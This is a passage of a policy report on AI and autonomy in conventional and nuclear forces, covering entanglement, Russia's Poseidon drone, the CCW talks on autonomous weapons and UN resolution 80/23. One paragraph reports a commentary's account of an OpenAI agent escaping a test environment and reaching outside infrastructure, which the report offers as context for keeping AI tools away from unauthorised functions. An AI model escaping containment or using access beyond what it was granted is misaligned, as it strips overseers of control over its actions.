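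There are signs of interest in both mobile missiles and launching before an attack lands. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for putting some land-based missiles on mobile launchers that travel by road, because better sensors and AI might expose the submarines. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, has said that China can retaliate "before the enemy's nuclear weapons land". Some analysts argue that India is also building the means to launch on warning, partly by storing its Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which let it attach the warheads in advance.

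The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* warns that swarms of conventional autonomous weapons might reveal hidden submarines or launchers. It says a government that feared this could put its nuclear forces on higher alert in a crisis, making accidental nuclear use more likely.

No existing declaration covers the search for another state's nuclear forces. The closest is the 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States to give leaders enough time in a crisis, but it concerns their own procedures. Directive 3000.09 does not apply either, because it excludes unarmed platforms, such as a search drone or a satellite.

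A stricter rule on human control would not help much here, because the threat comes from what the system can do. Even if an officer approved every image and every strike, China would still have to worry that the United States could find its launchers.

### Sensors and command links that serve both kinds of force

Human control matters more when conventional weapons threaten a nuclear command system. A satellite that watches for nuclear missiles also detects conventional ones, and a radio network that carries nuclear orders may also carry ordinary messages. Analysts call this overlap entanglement. An enemy could have good conventional reasons to attack such systems, but the state that lost them might think a nuclear strike was coming.

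A radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy, launched to clear a path for aircraft, might destroy a radar that also warns of nuclear attack, even though nobody had decided to blind the enemy's nuclear forces. An officer who had to approve each target might recognise the radar and refuse. A commander can also prevent the mistake by excluding the area from the drone's search, but only if planners know which radars serve both purposes, and states have reason to keep that secret.

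Requiring human approval does not prevent a dangerous strike when people choose the target deliberately. In May 2025, during its conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Kimball cites the attack as an example of the danger from autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting. But a human was in the loop throughout. Indian officers had selected the base, so the missile would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions.

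The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan did not forbid the strike, because it protects facilities such as reactors and enrichment plants but not air bases or command centres. India's promise of February 2026 would not have forbidden the strike either, because it covers only India's own decision to use nuclear weapons.

Attackers could also enter a command network through software. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, though he is very uncertain about it. Such an attack would be difficult because networks use different frequencies and software, an intruder who stays inside for long risks discovery, and nobody can test the malware on the real target. A failed attempt might also be dangerous, because a government that found an intruder in its nuclear network could take it for the start of a first strike. The nuclear promises do not mention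 such intrusions, and Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities.

Commercial AI has shown how an intrusion might happen without an order. *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a commentary published by the European Leadership Network in July 2026, describes a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The commentary does not treat the escape as evidence that a language model could break into nuclear command, but it calls for layered barriers that keep AI tools away from functions they have no authority to use. Nikita Gryazin, whom it quotes, wants governments to turn principles into practical safeguards.

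### Weapons that can carry either warhead

Some aircraft and missiles are dual-capable, meaning they can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Examples include China's DF-26 missile and the F-35A aircraft that Britain is buying. These weapons create a problem for both sides in a conventional war.

A country under attack cannot tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. After the Nur Khan strike, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming BrahMos was nuclear-armed. He had an interest in making the Indian attack sound reckless, but a supersonic missile crossing a shared border leaves very little time. Su and colleagues see a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI to speed up its response.

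Pakistan endorsed the 2024 REAIM document, which extends human control to "informing" decisions on nuclear use. Using software to judge whether an incoming missile is nuclear would test that commitment. The judgment surely informs such a decision, yet a person with 30 seconds could do little more than accept the software's answer. Pakistan could keep the commitment more easily by waiting for the missile to land, since the explosion would show whether the warhead was nuclear. Waiting is safe only if enough of Pakistan's own nuclear forces would survive a nuclear strike.

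An attacker hunting for conventional missiles can destroy nuclear ones. For example, the United States might use AI to find DF-26 launchers during a war over Taiwan because they threatened its ships. The same launchers may be part of China's nuclear force, so destroying them could also weaken China's ability to retaliate. This could happen even if an American officer approved every strike and complied fully with both American standards.

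A similar problem exists at sea. China's missile submarines patrol near its coast, where its attack submarines also operate. An American crew hunting the attack submarines could unintentionally threaten the missile submarines, according to research that Stefanick cites.

The nuclear promises apply to a dual-capable weapon only when its owner considers using a nuclear warhead. Until then, the conventional standard governs the same aircraft and much of the same software. A government could meet both standards by requiring human approval only once a nuclear warhead was on board, but no public declaration describes how the switch from one standard to the other would work.

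### Poseidon

Control after launch is a more serious question for Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, than for any other weapon. Poseidon is 24 metres long, has a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and can dive to 1,000 metres (Nilsen 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). It is meant to strike targets on the American coast after the first exchange of a nuclear war. President Putin said in October 2025 that a submarine had launched one and that the drone's reactor had run for a time. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, began sea trials on 17 August 2026.

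Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it flies a fixed course for only about half an hour. At the top speed of 60 to 70 knots reported in Mönch's *POSEIDON Reported to Have 2MT Warhead*, Poseidon would need three to four days to cover 10,000 kilometres. In that time a war could end, or the Russian leadership could learn that it had acted on a false alarm. Low-frequency radio reaches submarines only in the upper part of the ocean, so a Poseidon running at full depth would receive no signals. Mönch concludes that it would have to operate autonomously in every phase, presumably including the attack.

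Poseidon could rise towards the surface at set times to listen for orders. In Warrior Maven's *Just how much of a threat is Russia's Status-6 nuclear torpedo*, the American naval analyst Bryan Clark accepts that a recall is possible in theory, but says a mechanical failure or a lost link could stop the order from working, whereas a bomber has a crew that can turn back. Russia has not said whether Poseidon can receive a recall. According to Army Recognition's *Russia claims successful launch of Poseidon nuclear submarine drone*, there is also no public proof of reliable command and control in the deep ocean.

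How well Poseidon fits the promises depends on how Russia would use it. The Hertie School, a university in Berlin, asks whether it is a large torpedo or a vehicle that could roam the oceans for months waiting for an order to attack. If Russia fires it like a torpedo, a person makes the decision at launch, which preserves the "decisive role" for people that Russia promised in March 2026. If Russia sends it out in a crisis to wait, the decision to attack comes later, over a link that may fail. Its software would then need a rule for what to do if it loses contact. People would keep the decision if the rule were to return or shut down, but a rule to attack would create a sea-based system close to the most alarming account of Perimeter.

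Russia's promise probably extends to Poseidon, but it does not address loss of communication, recall or loitering. Russia's reply on military AI, which leaves out nuclear weapons, goes further and calls for a way to redirect a weapon or switch it off. If the same rule applied to nuclear weapons, a Poseidon that could not receive orders would violate it.

Russia is also testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, which flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours in October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. Radio works better in the air than underwater, so Burevestnik would be easier to recall than Poseidon if Russia has equipped it to receive a recall order.

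### The case that the separation is workable

Conventional and nuclear forces were entangled long before AI. In 1986 the United States had a public plan to send attack submarines after Soviet missile submarines in every phase of a war. Crews operated all of these submarines, yet the danger was much the same as it would be with autonomous weapons. This supports the view that war plans and geography create the risk, and that a stricter standard for autonomous weapons would remove little of it.

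Recent wars also suggest that nuclear-armed governments can tell conventional attacks from nuclear ones. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and struck air bases with bombers that had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine and could also carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike, and neither did Pakistan after the attack on Nur Khan. Two cases are too few to show that future leaders would be as restrained, and both attacks left most of the target country's nuclear forces intact.

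Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold because a successful first strike would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear forces at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Nobody could rehearse the attack, and a small error would have enormous consequences. She makes an exception for a sudden leap in AI capability, which could give one side an advantage before the other could adapt.

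AI can also help the defender. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) lists better deception, communication and attack warning among the ways new technology might protect nuclear forces. The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception.

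These arguments are strongest on submarines and weakest on entanglement. A president's doubts about an AI system would discourage a deliberate first strike, but they would not stop a conventional commander from destroying a radar without knowing whether it also served nuclear forces.

### Extending the promises

The simplest proposal, made in an article in War on the Rocks, is for the United States to seek agreements with other nuclear powers on the risks of placing nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles such as Poseidon. Most nuclear-armed states would give up little by agreeing, but Russia is unlikely to accept a ban on a weapon it has spent more than a decade developing. It might more readily promise that a Poseidon would never attack after losing contact.

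The European Leadership Network's commentary proposes lighter measures, under which states could give notice of exercises that involve autonomous or dual-capable systems and set up communication procedures for incidents with AI. The model is the Vienna Document, under which European states and others notify one another of large conventional manoeuvres. Such notice would make a search drone near a missile base less alarming in peacetime but would help little once a war had begun.

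Pakistan's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems addresses the central problem of entanglement. It would have to cover targeting by people as well as by AI, since the strike on Nur Khan did not require an autonomous weapon. It would also work only if states told one another which command posts to avoid, and they could use that information for targeting if the agreement broke down. Even without an agreement, a state could start by ordering its forces to keep autonomous weapons away from sites that satellites already show, such as large early-warning radars.

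Restraint would be riskier for the US military at sea. Research that Stefanick cites suggests the United States might limit anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines to reduce the risk of nuclear use. Unless the US Navy could tell missile submarines from attack submarines, it would have to let both pass, and in a war over Taiwan some of them would be attacking its ships.

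## Human control in the talks on autonomous weapons

An international treaty on autonomous weapons could replace the loose national standards for AI in conventional forces with a common rule. Campaigners have pressed for "meaningful human control" throughout the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a text that calls for "control and human judgment" instead. In November the member states declined to commit to turning that text into a treaty. Russia and the United States did the most to weaken both the text and the November decision.

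### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. The group put it forward in 2013, the year the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. The phrase was useful partly because governments could say whether they wanted people to control the use of force without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous, which diplomats could dispute for years.

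Article 36 wanted "meaningful" to rule out two things. One was a machine that attacks with no human involvement at all. The other was a person who presses a button because a computer has told him to, without understanding what he is attacking. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed what control would require:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the weapon, its purpose and its surroundings;
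- human judgement in time to matter, with a chance to intervene;
- someone who answers for the result.

Ten years later, "predictable" and "reliable" were among the words that American and Russian diplomats struck out of the expert group's text.

The CCW's member states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Two more followed in 2015 and 2016, and a review conference then set up the formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Many delegations at the first meeting liked the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", while others thought it too vague. The United States preferred the wording of its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two phrases differ mainly in timing, since a commander can exercise judgement hours before an attack, whereas "control" suggests somebody can still affect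 what the weapon does.

### Eleven principles and two tiers

The expert group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added another in 2019, and the member states endorsed all eleven that November. Several restate existing duties. The laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states must review new weapons for legality. Under others, states should assess risks, guard the weapons against hackers and terrorists, and avoid describing machines as if they were people. The states also agreed that the talks should take place in the CCW and should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

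Of the eleven principles, the one added in 2019 comes closest to the campaigners' demand. It provides that "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. The term leaves open who is in charge, because people also interact with machines they do not control. The word "control" appears in the principles only in the phrase "human command and control", the ordinary military term for who gives orders to whom. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, blames the two countries for a weak outcome at a session around that time. Both had objected to references to human control.

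Many governments then turned to a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a strict version in 2021. It would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It would limit the targets, area and duration of use of other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision. France, Germany and several other European states favoured a narrower ban, only on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war or that operate outside a responsible chain of command. That version fits the distinction France already makes between fully autonomous weapons and those with some autonomy.

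In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called for a treaty containing both prohibitions and restrictions (Automated Decision Research, *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). They wanted states to conclude it by 2026. A month later the CCW gave its expert group the more modest task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a voluntary code.

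### The definition of September 2026

The group spent thirty days in formal meetings over three years on a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The group officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late without missing a deadline, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, 5 September.

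Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be able to find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had different wording on each of these points.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By September 2026 |
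|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | "functionally integrated combination" | "combination" of parts "operating together" |
| Deaths | Main clause does not mention them | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Absence of a person | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
| Standard of control | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
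| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |
| Permitted targets | "restrict their use to military objects" | Dropped by July |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word appears | Added by July, deleted in September |

The first change, from "functionally integrated" to "operating together", may widen the definition. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains that the old wording limited the system to parts the weapon needs to work. It would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording is looser and might cover any networked sensor or computer that can help find a target. States might then have to review such equipment as if it were part of a weapon. The chair told the group that the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts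 this.

Before the adoption, the chair also recorded how the group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose its makers had in mind. On this reading, a Phalanx gun would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even when a sailor fires it by hand, because its automatic mode could bring down a crewed aircraft. The Pentagon instead classifies the gun by how its crew uses it.

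Another part of the paragraph is closer to American thinking. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people behind the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation. The phrase does not cover a class of targets from which the system chooses, so a weapon sent against a whole class still falls within the definition. Directive 3000.09 draws the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

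The line can be hard to apply. A commander might designate "the vehicles now in that valley" as a formation, but by the time the missile arrived, half of them might have left and a convoy of ambulances might have driven in.

### What became of "human control"

The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. This wording resembles Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and does not specify when people must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations in May 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise it beforehand.

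The draft gave the standard some content through five measures. States should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- keep the effects foreseeable by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning;
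- make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time, or that it disables itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures would rule out more than China's five features do. A drone swarm that nobody could recall and that could not disable itself would fail the fourth measure whether or not it killed indiscriminately. But none of the five measures requires a person to approve each attack, so Britain, France and the United States could have accepted them without giving up the weapons they want.

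By July 2026 the group had dropped the limit to military objects. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restoring it in a more exact form, limiting the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It warns, for example, that a weapon would strike civilians if its target list still included a civilian bus that had carried soldiers for a while and then returned to ordinary service.

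The July draft contained a new clause requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which remained in the text until the final session. The year before, in its reply on military AI, Russia had called the same four terms inappropriate for the discussion.

According to a Washington Post report of 26 September, American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text at the very end. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, says they made the changes in the last 15 hours. They removed the reference to ethics, the requirement that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes the last of these as the key loss. The Xinhua account by 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reports that the session was closed, with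 the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. It adds that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen. Austria publicly supported the main point a week after the session. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes by a few delegations.

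The American role in this seems odd, because Directive 3000.09 sets similar standards. Washington is probably willing to accept them as its own policy but not as a step towards an international rule.

The wording of the standard of control also changed. In September both the chair and the Turkish delegate described it as "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" clearly applies only to "judgment", so a government could argue that software may exercise the control, much as Russia's reply would let an "upper-level control system" intervene in place of an operator. The drafters may have meant nothing by the new order, but negotiators who had argued over single words for three years are unlikely to have moved this one by accident. The chair still presented the text as a requirement on how people use these weapons.

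Before the text was adopted, the delegate of Türkiye, which has no nuclear weapons, said that its references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Türkiye interprets "must" in the text as repeating duties that states already have. No consensus text can prevent a state from reading it this way, and the group's mandate had left the legal nature of the text open.

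Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not show all the progress the group had made, but still thought it was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. By then over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft elements, according to Automated Decision Research, up from 42 a year earlier. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the 128 members.

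### Software that recommends targets

The definition covers only systems that can engage a target, so it excludes software that only finds and recommends targets. If an officer approves a recommendation, the definition also excludes the weapon that then strikes, because the approval counts as human intervention, however little thought went into it.

The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli program that +972 Magazine described in April 2024 after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.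 If the officers' account is right, a person was in the loop for every strike, and the September text would not have applied to any of them. Article 36 had this sort of approval in mind when it chose the word "meaningful".

There are practical reasons for leaving such software out. The CCW experts' mandate is on weapons, and a rule on everything that informs an attack would also cover maps, databases and intelligence reports. Under the laws of war, the officer who approves a strike is already responsible for it. A narrower subject is also easier to agree on.

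But whether a system counts as autonomous depends only on the last step. Sari describes networks in which one sensor finds a target, an analytical program processes the data and a weapon acts on the result. The program may count as part of an autonomous weapon system if the weapon fires by itself, but not if an officer has to press a button first, even though the program does the same work in both cases. An army could therefore take a system out of the definition by adding the button.

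Some of the draft's safeguards were therefore poorly suited to the weapons it covered. The December version asked states to prevent automation bias, but that problem is worst where a person approves what software proposes, and the draft did not cover such systems. If the deleted requirement that people review the targets chosen by AI meant approving each target, any weapon that complied would no longer have been autonomous under the definition. The requirement makes more sense as a check on the kinds of target before a mission.

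### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the experts' text. The convention has five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and supporters of a treaty wanted a sixth. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028.

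Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) is the most detailed account available of the week's drafts. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but the wording then grew weaker over successive drafts.

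| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed words; "consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
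| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the conference ended just before 5:00 on Saturday, 21 November. States had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the draft final document gives the expert group a mandate to draft it in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

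Russia was the last state to refuse. It reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had not instructed him to agree to any negotiations. This matched Russia's public position in September, when it asked for a new mandate but wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions". The United States favoured voluntary norms. Løvold counts both among the states that gradually weakened the text, but Russia's firmness may have meant that American diplomats did not have to refuse at the end.

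The change of verb matters less than it seems. The UN General Assembly has told committees to "elaborate" conventions on organised crime and on cybercrime, and both efforts produced treaties. Under the CCW's own 2021 mandate, the experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations (2022)), and no treaty followed. Losing the presumption of a protocol mattered more, because those who want binding rules must now win the argument again in 2028, when any member can refuse. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" was also a serious loss, because the two words stood for the two tiers, and the group can now fulfil its mandate with a text that bans nothing.

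Still, the mandate is stronger than its predecessor in one respect, because the group now has to produce an instrument, whereas from 2024 to 2026 it had only to formulate elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, according to the Associated Press. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, leaves office at the end of 2026 without the treaty he had wanted by then. In den Bosch predicted in March that states would miss that deadline, according to ThePrint.

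### For and against a treaty

Supporters argue that the laws of war were written with human decisions in mind. They require attackers to spare civilians, the wounded and soldiers who surrender, but do not specify how far a person must take part in applying these rules. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations. A tank remains a military target for as long as it can fight, but a soldier can stop being one in a second, by raising his hands or collapsing from a wound, and the weapon would have to detect the change. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence or approach of a person.

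It also expects such weapons to spread. Armed groups might copy or steal them, and police forces might adopt them, although human rights law generally allows lethal force only as a last resort. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon that is not under meaningful human control. Austria fears that without a common rule each state will interpret the law in its own way.

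Russia replies that existing law applies in full and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. An American statement to the expert group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. If the same missile is semi-autonomous when a soldier picks the tank and autonomous when the missile does, the concern may be about how armies use weapons, and a ban on a type of weapon would not address it. This is a good argument against the ICRC's wider bans, but a weaker one against limits on area, duration and targets, which are rules about use.

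Opponents can also doubt that a treaty would restrain the states that matter. The treaties banning landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) were negotiated outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined either. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the landmine treaty because they wanted landmines for their own defence. A state might leave a ban on autonomous weapons for the same reason, and the war in Ukraine has shown how useful drones can be.

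Türkiye reads much of the September text as only repeating existing law. A treaty based on it would change little on paper, but it would turn broad duties into measures that a weapons inspector or a court could apply. Russia's resistance is hard to reconcile with its claim that the law is already sufficient, since writing down what the law requires should put no new burden on it. Russia presumably fears that a modest text would be expanded, which is also why Britain refuses to define autonomous weapons. The dispute is therefore mainly over what states would add to existing law, above all a ban on targeting people. The ICRC asked for that ban in August, but neither the July draft nor the November mandate contains it.

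### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on Austrian-led resolutions on autonomous weapons. It adopts them by majority vote, so no state has a veto, but they do not bind members. On 6 November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved that year's text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution encouraged the Geneva experts to finish their elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States voted against it, after supporting the 2023 and 2024 resolutions.

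According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 163 states voted for the new resolution in the same committee on 29 October 2026. Three weeks later, that majority could not get the word "negotiate" into the Geneva mandate. The nuclear-armed states' positions on a treaty are therefore a better guide to its prospects than the vote totals.

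| State | Vote in November 2025 | Position on a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Prefers voluntary norms |
| Russia | Against | Sees no need for new rules; refused to "negotiate" |
| China | Abstained | Accepts a ban on weapons with all its five features; wanted a mandate acceptable to all |
| United Kingdom | For | Relies on existing law; welcomed the September text |
| France | For | Supports two tiers with a narrow ban |
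| India | For | Wary of new rules; wants any talks to stay in the CCW |
| Pakistan | For | Wants a binding protocol |
| Israel | Against | Considers existing law sufficient |
| North Korea | Against | Has never joined the CCW |

Pakistan is the only nuclear-armed state that voted in favour and also demands a broad treaty. Britain and India could vote for the 2025 text without conceding much, because it left the work to the CCW, which decides by consensus.

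Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the November conference and includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. Those states could take the September text out of the CCW. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, so its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within a week. Russia has never joined, but China, which abstained in that vote, became a party in 2020.

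## Why no nuclear-armed state voted for the UN demand for human control

In 2025 the General Assembly also voted on AI in nuclear command for the first time. On 1 December it adopted resolution 80/23, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), six nuclear-armed states voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

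Most of the nine had already promised human control in some form, or did so within months.

| State | Vote on 80/23 | Its own position when it voted | Opposed the wider resolution on military AI that day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Promised control over "informing and executing" | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Against | Promised the same, and "political control" | No |
| France | Against | Promised control over "informing and executing" | No |
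| Russia | Against | No promise until March 2026 | Yes |
| China | Abstained | Promised control over the decision to use | No |
| India | Abstained | Promised that humans would take the decision to use | No |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Supported the principle without naming its own weapons | No |
| Israel | Against | None | Yes |
| North Korea | Against | None | Yes |

The governments that gave reasons objected to the wording, and some of their objections are fair. But their conduct over the following year suggests they are willing to affirm human control in language they choose, and much less willing when other states write the text and ask how they put that control into practice.

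### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico led the drafting. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons and which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Mexico had consulted other governments since July. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records Mexico telling the Assembly's disarmament committee that the draft would cost nothing and set up no new mechanism or process.

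In operative paragraph 1 of the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The demand therefore also covers older, rule-based equipment. It is broader than the promise Britain, France and the United States made in 2022, which covers only "critical" actions, and much broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, which covers only the decision to use the weapons.

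Paragraph 1 is broad but not demanding, because the Assembly does not define control or oversight. For example, sending a model's classification of a missile alarm straight to the President's advisers would probably break the promise on "informing", but a government could still say that officers were overseeing the system because they could switch it off. A government could therefore comply with the UN text and still do less than the three Western governments have promised.

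In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to state that AI will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform relevant forums about their measures, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Britain and the United States could answer that they have already published the affirmation. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has publicly explained how it puts human control into practice, for example by naming the steps that software may carry out without an officer's approval.

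Paragraph 2 also leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea if it uses the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Paragraph 1 isn't addressed to particular states, so it applies to all nine nuclear-armed states.

In paragraph 3, the Assembly calls for governments to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty members and regional forums. Most of those bodies include states without nuclear weapons, but no national declaration offers those states a part in deciding what human control of nuclear weapons means. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026, so that Mexico and its partners could bring a new text.

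In the preamble, the Assembly also quoted the nuclear-armed states. It took note of the Lima affirmation and urged other states to make similar ones. It attributed the wording on "informing and executing" to France and Britain, although the United States had signed the same paper in 2022. France and Britain voted against the text even though it cited their policy with approval, and China declined to support it though the Assembly had cited the Lima affirmation as an example.

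### The reasons governments gave

On 31 October 2025, after the committee had approved the draft, a French diplomat explained the vote on behalf of Britain, France and the United States. In this statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three states objected that the draft "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

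The Trump administration endorsed the full 2022 wording seven months before it gave the shorter version in its national report to the NPT conference. That makes it a little more likely that an editor cut "all actions critical to" for length and that the policy had not changed.

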